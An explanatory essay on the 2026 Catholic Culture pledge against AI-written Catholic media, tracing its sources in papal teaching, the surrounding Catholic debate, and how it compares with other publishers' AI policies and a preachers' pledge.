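# The Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text

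## What the pledge says and where it came from

The *Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text* (PAACCT) is a public statement about artificial intelligence in Catholic media. The American website Catholic Culture published it on 7 October 2026. Thomas Mirus and Eamonn Clark, who wrote it, ask Catholic institutions, writers, editors, artists and media producers to publicly renounce certain uses of AI and to be responsible and honest about any use that remains. The pledge is still open for signatures.

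The pledge is mainly about generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large bodies of data. To build a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts well what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model responds to a user's request by composing a reply piece by piece. Other models do something comparable with pictures and voices. The result is often a finished article or illustration of the kind magazines and publishing houses put out, and readers may not be able to tell that no person made it. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on the ethics of AI, observes that software trained on the results of human creativity can produce text and images "indistinguishable from human compositions", and connects this to a growing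 crisis of truth in public life.

Catholic Culture has a stake in the matter because it produces a lot of content. It runs a news service called Catholic World News, publishes commentary and reviews, produces podcasts and audiobooks, and keeps a library that includes the catechism and writings of the Church Fathers. It asks readers for donations to fund this work. Mirus is president of its parent organisation, Trinity Communications, and editor-in-chief of the website. He hosts two of the podcasts, co-hosts a third about film, and wrote and performed the theme music for one of them.

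Clark is less prominent on the site. The page for a podcast episode of 14 October, *Explaining the Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text w/ Eamonn Clark*, names him as co-author and links to his YouTube channel. The pledge appeared under the byline "Catholic Culture", with an introductory note that Mirus alone signed. That may be why Eric Sammons (2026) attributed the pledge to Mirus in *Why I Didn't Sign the Pledge Against AI Catholic Content*. Sammons writes the editor's column at *Crisis Magazine*, a Catholic opinion magazine, and his piece appeared the day after the pledge.

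### The page, part by part

Mirus opens with an editor's note that calls thought and communication "essential human activities" and presents the pledge as a way for Catholics to defend them together against an "ongoing attempt to replace them" with AI. Signatories promise in public to "eschew certain uses of AI" and to use it responsibly and honestly otherwise. Mirus expects the pledge to show readers how the signatories work and to give Catholic media a standard for what he calls "Catholic use and non-use of AI", which covers how to use AI as well as when to avoid it.

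The preamble follows the note and gives the reasons for the promise. It starts with a long quotation from *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, and Catholics give it considerable weight. In the quoted passage, Leo warns against equating AI with human intelligence. He also writes of "so-called artificial intelligences", and Mirus uses "so-called" in his note too.

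Two weeks after Mirus and Clark singled out this passage, the columnist George Weigel quoted it in Catholic World Report's *AI and evangelization* (2026). He recalled that he and Cardinal Grzegorz Ryś, the archbishop of Kraków, had agreed in a July conversation that it was the encyclical's crucial teaching on AI. The pledge therefore starts from a text that other Catholic commentators also regard as central. That does not show that the text supports everything Mirus and Clark go on to ask, because a warning about what AI is does not by itself settle what a writer may do with it.

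The pledge itself follows, written in the first person, and Sammons reproduces two of its clauses. In one, signatories state that using AI "to substitute for human thought, conversation, creativity, and expression" does "inherent harm", and that there are "potential harms" even when AI serves only as a "background tool" for people who make texts or digital media. They conclude that they have a general duty to use AI "in a responsible and honest way", with the condition "if I choose to use it at all."

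The two reasons differ in strength. Inherent harm lies in a practice itself, whatever its results. On this view, an essay that a chatbot wrote in a person's place does harm even if every sentence is true and every reader enjoys it. Potential harm depends on what happens. For example, a writer who has software transcribe an interview may do no harm, or may print a misquotation because the software transcribed a word incorrectly. The pledge treats AI in the background as risky but not wrong in itself, which leaves room for a duty to use it well.

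The list includes thought, creativity and expression, as one would expect in a pledge for writers and artists. It also includes "conversation", which seems to cover chatbots used as companions or teachers as well as ghostwriters. The clause also covers "digital and written material", which is broad enough to include a podcast or a parish website.

In the other clause that Sammons reproduces, the signatory promises to verify that "any and all research data provided by AI engines" has support from "non-AI-compromised sources". The clause applies when the signatory makes "positive use" of the information in published work. For example, a writer who asks a chatbot how many bishops attended a certain council must find the figure in a source that AI has not compromised before printing it. If the writer drops the figure, or was only curious, the clause seems to require nothing. Because the promise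 covers "any and all" data, it has no exception for small facts or for subjects the writer already knows well.

The pledge implicitly permits some use of AI, since its promise to check what AI supplies would otherwise be pointless. The condition at the end of the general duty also suggests this. Catholic Culture runs a banner across its pages that reads "No AI writing!", with a line below it about setting a standard for Catholic media and a link to the pledge. Strictly speaking, the banner is compatible with the pledge, because a person can use a chatbot to look for sources and still write every word of an article. But somebody who sees only the banner will probably conclude that Catholic Culture and its fellow signatories don't use AI at all, which is more than they have promised.

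Below the pledge is a part headed "conditions and clarifications", which, according to Mirus's note, answers questions about specific uses of AI that the pledge allows or prohibits. This part is important because signatories can see from a phrase like "substitute for human thought" what to worry about, but an editor cannot determine from it whether a spelling checker, a machine translation or a summary of a long document is acceptable. Both clauses that Sammons quotes govern how people use AI once they have decided to use it, and neither forbids a particular use.

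The page ends with the current list of signatories. Catholic Culture describes them as "a number of Catholic institutions, publications, writers, and media producers", and the podcast page mentions prominent writers, thinkers and artists. Sammons, who declined to sign, says that Mirus invited many people in Catholic media and that "many fine people I highly respect" accepted. None of these descriptions includes a signatory's name, and it is not clear from the commentary that followed the pledge in October who has signed or how the conditions apply to particular uses of AI.

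Individuals and institutions can join by filling out an online application form. Mirus asks applicants to read the whole page first, which makes sense if the conditions contain so much of the detail. He also writes that it is not too late to sign and that Catholic Culture will keep adding names. It is a little odd that institutions can sign, since the quoted clauses use "I". When a magazine, rather than a single columnist, promises to verify its research, it has to answer for the habits of every contributor, including those who have never seen the pledge.

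A week after publication, Mirus and Clark discussed the pledge on the Catholic Culture Podcast. The episode is titled as an explanation of the pledge, and its notes link to the pledge and to Clark's channel but do not summarise the conversation.

### The months before the pledge

Mirus writes that the signatories are "following the lead of Pope Leo XIV", who published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. Hannah Brockhaus (2026), in a news report also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented it that day as a warning about a "culture of power" that the digital revolution and AI are feeding. The letter covers far more than writing. According to a chapter outline in Author Media's *Pope Leo XIV Gives Catholic Novelists Green Light to Use AI*, its subjects include work, surveillance, autonomous weapons and international governance, and its last chapter contrasts the Christian belief that God became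 flesh with the hope of remaking human beings with technology. The same outline says that Leo treats AI as a valuable tool that needs vigilance, and avoids both naive optimism and outright rejection.

That title shows how differently people read the letter. An outlet for authors took the letter as permission for novelists to use AI, and less than five months later Mirus and Clark put a passage from it at the top of a pledge against AI content. On public radio, the host of WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* took a position somewhere in between, telling listeners that the encyclical was not "an anti-tech screed" and describing it as a call to keep humanity at the centre of the technological revolution.

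Some Catholics wished the encyclical had been harsher on AI. The Polish site PCh24.pl relayed their complaints in *USA* (2026), its summary of a report in the *National Catholic Register*, an American Catholic newspaper. Ned Desmond, a former Silicon Valley executive, thought the pope should have forbidden the use of AI, and called the encyclical a missed opportunity to stress the dangers of chatbots. Matthew Walther, who founded the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, found its treatment of AI disappointingly cautious and even naive. He feared people would take the pope's talk of a tool with ethical uses as consent to the spread of AI.

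According to PCh24.pl, Pope Leo told priests not to write their homilies with AI, asked young people not to let it do their homework, and warned against simulating human voices and faces. He did not forbid Catholics to use AI altogether. The pledge takes roughly the same approach, excluding certain uses and requiring judgement for the rest, so Mirus's claim to be following Leo holds up on that point. The pledge adds a public signature and rules meant for people who publish.

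"The Rise of the Catholic Anti-AI Movement", the August 2026 *Register* report that PCh24.pl summarised, is the fullest account of the opposition to AI that was already forming when Mirus sent out his invitations. Its opening example is Eliza Monts, a writer and influencer from Charleston, South Carolina, who listed five advantages and 37 disadvantages of AI that she found in the encyclical. The count gives little indication of how important each item is, and the exercise mostly strengthened an opinion that Monts already held. She now actively supports the movement.

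The *Register* found opponents of AI in several lines of work. Walther called AI an evil that everyone should reject. Lily Abadal, a philosophy teacher at the University of South Florida, also opposes it. Chris Lewis, founder of the Catholic art studio Baritus, described art made with AI as a mockery of real creativity, and the artist Kate Capato warned Catholics to watch for AI images entering sacred places and especially the liturgy. PCh24.pl, which summarized the news for Polish readers, illustrated its summary with a picture that it labelled as AI-generated.

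These people's reasons went well beyond authorship. Some objected to data centres and the electricity, water and land they use. Others said that AI is on its way to replacing human thinking when it should be improving it, or that chatbots are dangerous for children. Marc Barnes, who edits the Catholic magazine *New Polity* and teaches at the College of St. Joseph the Worker in Steubenville, Ohio, has criticised chatbots in particular, including those trained only on Catholic sources. Some Catholics who share his view object to the chat format but accept that the underlying language models may have legitimate uses. Opponents therefore disagreed about what exactly Catholics should give up.

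Barnes and his colleagues have tried to organise opposition to AI. In *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance*, New Polity announced an October event on AI in Steubenville for Catholic organisations and thinkers, supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The *Register* also reported plans for a gathering in Pittsburgh the following spring to organise Catholic resistance to the normalisation of generative AI.

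Other Catholics in the article wanted to stay involved in AI. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who created the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, argued that Catholics should build better systems instead of withdrawing from the field, and Taylor Black, who directs AI work at Microsoft, took a similar view. A few days later, Fr. Robert Spitzer (2026), a Jesuit, replied to the article in *A Response To NCR's "The Rise of the Catholic Anti-AI Movement"*. He called it "rather balanced" and said Catholics should take the dangers it described seriously, but he denied that generative AI is evil in itself.

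The movement's size is hard to judge. The *Register*'s radio programme, in an episode listed as EWTN's *Catholics Against AI*, called it "small but growing". Sammons had noticed something similar in June, when he wrote in *AI on the Brain* (2026) that many young people were strongly hostile to AI and went well beyond worrying about their jobs to believing that the technology is evil. These are impressions from journalists who follow Catholic affairs closely, and none of them gives a head count.

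On 3 September the American bishops' conference released a single page of general guidance, "10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity", which Catholic Culture covered in *USCCB publishes brief text on AI*. Just over a month later, Catholic Culture published the pledge. Mirus and Clark asked people who make Catholic media to put their names to a commitment about their own work. This was much narrower than Walther's demand that everyone reject AI, and it left data centres and the chatbot business to other campaigners.

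## Why the authors see harm in machine writing

Mirus and Clark's claim of "inherent harm" is a conclusion. Their reasons appear in Mirus's note, the encyclical passage at the head of the preamble, and the wording of the clause. Together these texts suggest an argument in four steps, which is reconstructed below in words that are not Mirus and Clark's own.

1. AI imitates human language without experience, understanding or a conscience.
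2. Thought and communication are essential human activities.
3. When people use AI as a substitute for these activities, they put an imitation in the place of a person's act.
4. That is a harm in itself, even when the text is accurate.

A reader can accept what this argument assumes about machines and about people and still reject its conclusion.

### What AI lacks

In the passage that Catholic Culture prints, Leo acknowledges that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can perform them, and bring "tangible benefits across many fields". But he says they have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He also says they have no moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for the consequences.

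Leo adds that these systems "do not understand what they produce", using "understand" in a demanding sense. He would deny that a chatbot understands forgiveness, because it has never forgiven anyone or needed forgiveness, even though it may explain forgiveness correctly, answer questions about it and point out a student's mistake. He writes that people grow through choices and mistakes, whereas what developers call learning in a machine is "statistical adaptation". Developers adjust a model's numerical settings until its output fits the data better.

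Improvements in AI therefore don't refute him. Spitzer, the Jesuit who answered the *Register*'s report on Catholic opponents of AI, is enthusiastic about the technology's abilities and credits it with breakthroughs that would otherwise have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. But in the same article he writes that AI "will never be human" and will never be capable of self-consciousness or free action.

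The Vatican had already made a longer case in *Antiqua et nova*. Pope Francis approved that note on 14 January 2025, and the Vatican released it two weeks later (Wooden, 2025, *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*). It mainly distinguishes between two meanings of "intelligence". Engineers usually define intelligence by function, so a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. In the Christian tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. The Vatican concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

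That conclusion rests on an account of how people know things. The Vatican takes from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas a distinction between *intellectus*, the inward grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning. Both belong to a being whose body and soul form a single nature. People gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and a device that works only with data has no such experiences to learn from.

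The Vatican is more cautious than Leo at one point, where it writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently", which does not appear in Leo's list of what AI lacks, seems to allow that a later system might. Elsewhere the Vatican is firmer, describing AI's limitations as inherent and denying that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy.

Leo also has a theological reason to care about the body. In *Magnifica e ferita*, notes for a lecture in Rieti, Italy, Antonio Spadaro (2026) reads the encyclical as a document about algorithms that culminates in the flesh, meaning the Christian belief that God became a human being. He begins with Francis of Assisi, who in December 1223 asked a man in nearby Greccio to prepare a manger with hay, an ox and a donkey. Spadaro writes that Francis already had faith and theology but wanted something to see and touch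 in a place he shared with other people. For a Christian who thinks this way, a correct statement about Christmas leaves out much of what there is to communicate.

Catholic World Report's *Why Catholics can and should resist AI* opens with a related story about the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. In 2016 some young computer animators showed him an AI-generated sequence of writhing figures that they thought might suit a zombie video game. Miyazaki talked about a disabled friend who struggles with basic movements, then said, "Whoever creates this stuff has no idea what pain is." The animators had presumably felt pain, so his complaint seems to have been that they had produced an image of suffering without thinking about anyone who suffers. That complaint is closer to the pledge's concern than a list of what machines lack, because it is about what people stop doing when software does it for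 them.

### Could Leo be wrong about AI experience?

Cameron Berg thinks Leo has claimed too much. Berg founded and directs Reciprocal Research, which studies AI consciousness, and he made his case in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. TaxProf Blog's *WSJ* excerpts it at length. He praises much of the encyclical, including its criticism of a few companies that build their own values into systems used by billions. He objects to the lines that Mirus and Clark quote. He writes that in one "overconfident paragraph", Leo settles whether AI could ever have an inner life without giving an argument, admitting how little anyone knows about consciousness, or looking at the research.

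Berg compares this with the Church's record on slavery, for which Leo apologises in the same encyclical. Popes authorised perpetual slavery in the fifteenth century, and as late as 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal authority, ruled that slavery did not contradict natural and divine law. Berg argues that the Church used its most authoritative tools to decide who deserved moral concern and was catastrophically wrong for centuries. He thinks it may be making the same kind of mistake again. He limits the comparison, because the humanity of an enslaved person was self-evident, while the moral claims of an AI system are speculative. He asks for careful investigation.

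Berg is right that the passage contains no real argument about consciousness. A Catholic could answer that *Antiqua et nova* supplies one, since it derives the limits of AI from the view that human beings are a unity of body and soul. But someone who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept the answer. The argument also proves less than Leo needs, because it gives reason to think that AI lacks human experience but leaves open whether it might have some other kind.

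Other parts of Leo's list are harder to dispute. Even if Berg is right and Leo is wrong about experience, joy, pain and conscience, a chatbot still could not answer for an article as an editor can. If the article defames someone, the editor has to apologise and perhaps pay damages. The Vatican likewise holds that people who use AI for a task remain ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. For a publisher, this accountability may be the most important difference between a chatbot and a contributor.

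It is tempting to conclude that Berg's objection doesn't affect the pledge at all. Suppose an AI system did have experiences, and a columnist put her name to an essay that it had written. She still would not have thought the matter through, so there would still be a substitution. However, the essay would no longer be a mere imitation of someone's thought. It would be the work of another mind, which makes the case look a lot like ghostwriting, and most people do not regard ghostwriting as harmful in itself. The pledge's objection to machines in particular therefore depends partly on Leo being right about what they lack. (If he were wrong, the columnist would also have to ask whether she was treating her ghostwriter fairly.)

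### What a person does by writing

Mirus calls thought and communication "essential human activities", which plausibly means that they are a large part of living well as a human being. It cannot mean that people who are unable to think or communicate are worth less, because the Vatican insists that human dignity remains intact in an unborn child or an unconscious person, and warns against valuing people for the work they can perform.

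*Antiqua et nova* supports that reading. The Vatican quotes Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know, and finds this desire especially evident in people's ability to create and to understand meaning. It also quotes the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, on how people help one another search for truth by sharing what they have discovered "or think they have discovered". On this view, people also communicate when they are unsure or mistaken, and the text is only one part of an exchange between them.

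A columnist writing about a new law often has to work out what she thinks of it, and her readers can then argue with her judgement. If she asks a chatbot for the column instead, she may never form a judgement, and readers who write in to disagree are not disagreeing with anyone. This is roughly what it means to replace a person's act with an imitation, even though the printed column might look the same.

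William C. Graham (2026), in *AI might be eating what remains of your Catholic soul*, considers administrators who turn to AI when they have to explain what makes their institutions Catholic. He calls this an affront to human dignity and points out that they would be doing what they deplore in students. The comparison is a good one. A teacher who sets an essay on grace wants the student to think about grace, and someone who asks a college president what makes the college Catholic probably wants to learn whether the president has an answer. A chatbot could produce a sensible paragraph about chapel, theology courses and service to the poor, but it would be true of a great many colleges.

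Some writing contains very little of the writer's thought to begin with. A parish secretary's notice that the car park will close on Saturday is communication in the ordinary sense, but parishioners lose nothing they wanted from her if AI writes it.

The clause on inherent harm also leaves open who is harmed. It may be readers, who believe that a person is addressing them when nobody is. The Vatican says that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and calls doing so for fraudulent purposes a grave ethical violation. But an honest label would end the deception, so deception cannot be what makes the harm inherent. The argument has to rest on something that a label doesn't restore, such as the writer's own thinking or the contact between writer and reader.

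### Does it matter who wrote it?

Suppose a Catholic magazine prints an explanation of the Immaculate Conception and labels it as AI-written. The text correctly explains that God preserved Mary from original sin from the first moment of her existence, and it warns against confusing this doctrine with the virgin birth of Jesus. The explanation is as true as it would be if a theologian had written it, and a reader who had confused the two doctrines is better informed after reading it.

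Readers seem to suffer little harm here. People who consult the *Catechism* don't know who drafted a given paragraph either, and they trust it because the pope approved it. An editor who understands the doctrine, checks the AI text and takes responsibility for it does something similar on a much smaller scale. The loss is mainly the writer's. Anyone who explains a doctrine in their own words soon discovers which parts they don't understand, and nobody at the magazine has that experience when AI writes the text. But it seems odd to call this loss a harm unless somebody there ought to have written the explanation.

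Human ghostwriting poses a different problem for the pledge. A bishop who delivers a ghostwritten speech has handed over much of the thinking and nearly all of the expression. If substitution is harmful because the named speaker did not compose the words, ghostwriting is harmful for the same reason. Yet Catholics accept ghostwriting even when popes use it. Cardinal Michael von Faulhaber drafted *Mit brennender Sorge*, the 1937 encyclical in which Pius XI protested the Nazi government's treatment of the Church, and Catholics read it as the pope's letter.

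The pledge's wording does not condemn a bishop who uses a ghostwriter, because it concerns AI that substitutes for *human* thought and expression, and a ghostwriter's thought is human. Mirus and Clark therefore seem to think the harm is that no person is behind the words. This view has some merit, since a ghostwriter may have lost a parent and can draw on that when he writes for a funeral. He can also resign over a sentence he believes is false. Chatbots also produce objections and refusals, but on Leo's account there is no conscience behind them.

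Still, the contrast between an AI-written speech and a ghostwritten one is less sharp than it looks. If a bishop studies an AI draft, throws out half of it and believes every word of the rest, he is the person behind the words. The two kinds of speech differ most when the bishop simply reads out the AI draft, because then nobody has meant any of it.

Catholics mostly pray in words that other people wrote, from the psalms to the Hail Mary, and they can also pray in words written by a machine. If a chatbot composes a short prayer for a sick child and the child's mother prays it, the prayer is hers, because she can mean the words wherever they came from. But if she only has the chatbot generate a prayer and thinks that is enough, nobody has prayed. The Vatican warns against this kind of substitution when it writes that people who replace relationships with God and others with technology risk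 ending up with "a lifeless image".

Many readers value the psalms partly because they believe someone in distress once cried out in those words. A book of machine-made prayers cannot offer them that, although it might still help them pray. The speaker's own part matters even more in a homily. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) quotes the reason Leo gave priests in February for writing homilies without AI: "To give a true homily is to share faith," which he said AI will never be able to do. By Leo's standard, a priest who reads out an AI homily may teach sound doctrine but still fail to share faith.

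So authorship matters a great deal when readers or listeners are looking for someone's judgement, testimony or company, and much less when they want information. Sammons seems to hold a similar view. He supports many uses of AI, but doesn't believe that opinion pieces should "ever be offloaded to machines". His position on opinion pieces is as absolute as anything in the pledge, but it applies only to that kind of writing.

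### Inherent harm, intrinsic evil and risk

The pledge claims that machine writing does inherent harm, which people can easily mistake for the weaker claim that it risks harm or the stronger claim that it is intrinsically evil. Amputating a leg to save a patient's life does inherent harm, because the patient loses the leg however well the operation goes. Infection is a risk of amputation, because it happens to some patients and not to others. In Catholic moral theology, an intrinsic evil is an act that is wrong in every circumstance because of what the person chooses to do, whatever the motive or the result. Amputation is not an intrinsic evil, because a surgeon may rightly perform it for a good enough reason.

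Nothing Mirus and Clark write in the clause implies that substitution is an intrinsic evil. A parish that needed flood warnings in six languages by nightfall could have AI write them, accept whatever is lost when no person composes them, and do nothing wrong. The duty they derive is responsible and honest use, which is milder than the word "inherent" might suggest.

This matters for Spitzer's argument against people who called AI itself evil, which he published on 28 August 2026, almost six weeks before the pledge. He gives abortion, fetal experimentation and physician-assisted suicide as examples of intrinsic evils. Generative AI does not belong with them, he argues, because using it "does not always directly cause unjust irreparable harm or the negation of human dignity". Since many uses cause neither, he concludes that Catholics are free to use it with caution or avoid it completely, but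 should not call it evil.

His conclusion is sound, but his test is unusual, because Catholic moral theologians do not normally require irreparable harm before they call an act intrinsically evil. The *Catechism*, for example, condemns lying as wrong by its very nature, though most lies do no irreparable harm. He could reach the same conclusion more simply by noting that "using generative AI" doesn't describe one kind of act. It covers designing an alloy, forging a photograph and drafting a shopping list, and no single moral judgment could apply to them all.

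The same point limits how far Spitzer's argument counts against the pledge. Mirus and Clark object to one use of generative AI, not to the technology itself, so a person can accept all of Spitzer's argument and still think that use does harm. To answer the pledge, Spitzer would need a case in which AI substitutes for human thought or expression and nobody loses anything. He comes close when he praises AI for doing long, tedious tasks that most people would find boring and undignified. If some of those tasks involve writing, such as routine letters, it is hard to see what inherent harm comes from handing them over. Mirus and Clark could reasonably reply that a routine letter hardly counts as human expression, but that reply would narrow their claim.

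Spitzer is closer to the pledge on conversation than his conclusion suggests. He sees "inherent dangers" in chatbots that simulate human beings and falsely portray sympathy, friendship or morality, and he wants Catholic systems, including his own MagisAI, not to pretend to be human. But a danger is different from a harm, because something can always be dangerous without harming most of the people who use it.

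Sammons finds the pledge's language "too broad and sweeping". He quotes the statement about inherent harm as an example and writes that he is "not sure how much" he agrees. Sammons knows the subject. By June he had spent a year writing a book called *The Catholic Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, as he told readers of Crisis Magazine.

The wording gives him grounds for doubt, and "conversation" is probably the most difficult word in it. A woman who practises Italian with a chatbot before a holiday is using AI as a substitute for human conversation, at least in the plain sense of the words. She might get more from an Italian neighbour, but if she doesn't have one, she probably wouldn't practise at all without the chatbot, and it would be strange to tell her she has been harmed. A lonely man who stops seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot is in a very different position. The clause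 covers both of them, and "inherent" suggests that the difference between them doesn't matter.

Mirus and Clark could defend the clause by stressing the word "substitute". If a person could not or would not have had the conversation without AI, then perhaps AI has not substituted for anything. On this reading, the clause would not apply to the woman practising Italian. But then nobody could tell whether a use is inherently harmful without knowing what it displaced, so the claim would depend on circumstances more than its wording suggests.

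### How much support the encyclical gives

Spitzer and Mirus both appeal to Leo, each with some justification. Spitzer cites paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo recognizes AI as a "valuable tool". The passage in the preamble also refers to "tangible benefits". Both phrases are consistent with a pledge that permits some use of AI.

The word "tool" can even support Mirus and Clark's argument, because a tool extends what its user does. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* describes AI as "an extension of human power" and "a tool, not a person". A carpenter who uses an electric saw is still doing carpentry, but someone who orders a finished table is not, even if he chooses the wood. Leo can therefore value AI as a tool without contradicting Mirus and Clark, who object to it as a substitute.

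In the passage they quote, Leo makes no judgement about writing. The practical proposals that Spitzer takes from the encyclical concern independent oversight of technology companies, autonomous weapons, the treatment of workers and the protection of children, not who writes an article. This emphasis fits the date on which Leo signed the letter, 15 May 2026, which was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

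*Antiqua et nova* supports the pledge somewhat more, because in it the Vatican says that the means people use matter morally as well as their ends. A good article therefore doesn't fully justify the way someone produced it. But the Vatican also asks people to judge AI by how they direct and use it, and it treats the harm of replacing relationships with technology as potential, writing of what "we risk".

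The claim that replacing human writing with machine writing is harmful in itself is therefore Mirus and Clark's own, though they build it on papal teaching about what machines lack. Leo's remark about homilies supports it for that one kind of speech. The claim is most convincing where an audience has good reason to expect a person's own thought, and weakest for plain information and routine messages. Even if limited to cases where audiences have good reason for that expectation, it would cover much of what Catholic media publish, including opinion columns, film reviews and spiritual reflections.

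## Where assistance ends and substitution begins

Mirus and Clark object to AI as a substitute for a person, so anyone who wants to keep the pledge has to be able to tell substitution from assistance. AI is a substitute when it does the thinking, writing or making in a person's place, and it assists when it supports work whose thought and expression remain the person's own. A columnist who asks a chatbot for 800 words on Lent and prints the result has used it as a substitute. If she writes the column herself and has software check it for typing errors, the software has assisted her.

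Most uses of AI in writing fall somewhere between these two. Separate programs used to do separate jobs, but a chatbot can correct, rephrase, translate and draft, and the writer moves from one job to the next by typing another request. The columnist might start by asking it to fix her commas, then ask for a warmer opening and, because the column is short, a few paragraphs on fasting. The chatbot has now written a third of the column, though she never decided to hand it over. Ordinary office software makes this easy, since the assistant built into Microsoft Word offers to do the writing as soon as someone opens a new document, according to Patheos' *The Ethical Problems with AI Sermons*.

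In *The Morality of Using AI in Creative Fields*, a podcast episode from February, Sammons (2026) described AI use as a spectrum. It starts with spelling checkers and sentence completion. The next use is finding synonyms, for which he prefers Google's Gemini to an online thesaurus because he finds its suggestions better. Further along, AI cleans up a paragraph or edits a whole piece line by line. Then it turns the writer's outline into an article, and at the far end it produces the article from a single prompt. Sammons does not object to the early uses, but he starts to feel uncomfortable when AI writes the article from an outline.

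That seems the right place to hesitate, because when an AI writes from an outline, the writer supplies the argument and the AI supplies the sentences. Mirus and Clark list "thought" and "expression" separately, so an article made this way would presumably count as substitution even if every idea in it came from the writer. In practice, the writer also skips some of the thinking. If her outline reads "parish closures hurt the elderly," writing the paragraph herself would make her explain how, and she may discover that her real complaint is about bus service.

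### Four sets of rules

Catholic publishers have had to decide where assistance ends, if only to tell contributors what they will accept. Crisis Magazine does this in two sentences on its submissions page. U.S. Catholic, a magazine published by the Claretian Missionaries, has a longer policy, updated in January 2026. The Catholic Media Association, which serves Catholic publishers and journalists in the United States and Canada, added a section on AI to its code of fair publishing practices. Christian (2025) reported on that section in *Catholic Media Association releases new AI guidelines to keep ‘human dignity’ central* in October 2025, almost a year before the pledge.

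The table compares these rules with the two clauses of the pledge that Sammons quotes. The pledge's "conditions and clarifications" cover particular uses separately. An empty cell means the wording does not address that subject.

| | Drafting | Editing | Research | Images | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Substituting AI for human thought and expression does "inherent harm" | | Signatories confirm AI-supplied data in "non-AI-compromised sources" before making positive use of it in published work | Substituting AI for human "creativity" does inherent harm | Signatories use AI in an "honest way" |
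| Crisis Magazine | The human author writes the whole article | Writers may use AI to clean up and tighten an article | | | |
| U.S. Catholic | No articles written by AI; editors may reject work with significant AI use | Staff do not rely on AI for editing | AI may suggest story ideas, which staff review; staff check facts against primary sources without AI | No AI photographs and no AI editing of news photos; no art made solely with AI, except for a specific editorial purpose; no AI images in advertisements | Writers tell the editors about any use; the magazine always discloses AI art, and other uses "when appropriate" |
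| Catholic Media Association | People supervise and fact-check AI content before release | | AI can make news gathering and data analysis more efficient; people review what it produces | No AI images that members suspect or know to be misleading depictions of reality | Members clearly disclose when AI generates editorial or creative content |

Crisis and U.S. Catholic seem furthest apart on editing largely because their rules mostly cover different people. Crisis tells writers what they may do before they submit an article, while U.S. Catholic tells readers what its own staff will do afterwards, explaining that editing is an art that relies on a human eye. A freelance writer could send the same essay, tightened with AI, to both magazines as long as she told U.S. Catholic that she had used AI.

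The association is the most permissive about drafting. A member newspaper could print an article that AI had written, provided that it labelled the article and a person had checked it. This is less surprising in a professional association than in a magazine, since the association's members do many kinds of work. Its president, Kerry Weber, also said that the committee wanted to be encouraging as well as cautious. Mirus and Clark, however, think that a label and a fact-check would not remove the harm.

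Each magazine also relies on a word that is open to interpretation. U.S. Catholic may reject articles with "significant" AI use but doesn't say how much use is significant. Crisis expects authors to have "fully written" their articles but lets them use AI to tighten the text. Strictly speaking, an author whose sentences AI has rewritten did not write all of them. The rule makes sense if "written" means composing the piece rather than settling its final wording. An editor can work with that reading, but a contributor may not guess it.

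### The St. Dunstan Pledge

In the spring of 2026, some preachers avoided such questions of degree by signing the St. Dunstan Pledge for Preachers, which rules out generative AI in "the brainstorming, planning, drafting, or writing" of their sermons. Signatories also promise to use their own words, quote only words that other people wrote or spoke, and find, evaluate and cite their own sources. They say preaching the Gospel is a trust that requires their effort, their prayers and whatever skill they have. A preacher at St. Clement's Church in Canada described the pledge in a sermon at the end of May, without naming an author.

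Signatories may still use what the pledge terms "non-generative" AI. They can have it transcribe voice memos of their drafts, read documents aloud, or correct spelling and basic grammar. They can also follow recommendations from a podcast app or YouTube, and run a basic Google search as long as they ignore the AI overview.

In one respect this is much stricter than Mirus and Clark's pledge, which lets signatories do research with AI if they confirm the results. Someone who signed both could ask a chatbot about the Council of Trent for a magazine article, but not for a sermon. The St. Dunstan Pledge applies only to preaching, however, and it ends with a commitment to fair working conditions and to clergy jobs "reasonable for one person to fill". The preacher at St. Clement's imagined a pastor in London late on a Saturday night, after a week of sick children and a parish emergency, tempted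 to use ChatGPT just this once. A promise may help her resist, but a lighter workload would also help, so the commitment on working conditions is sensible.

Many clergy already distinguished between using AI to write sermons and using it to prepare them. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) cited a 2024 Barna Group survey in which 12% of senior Protestant clergy were comfortable using AI to write sermons, while 43% saw merit in using it for preparation and research. Clergy have had better tools since that survey. Among Catholics, Cameli (2026) urged priests not to let AI write their homilies, and asked the same of parents, teachers and catechists, in *Priests*, a June article for the Jesuit magazine *America*.

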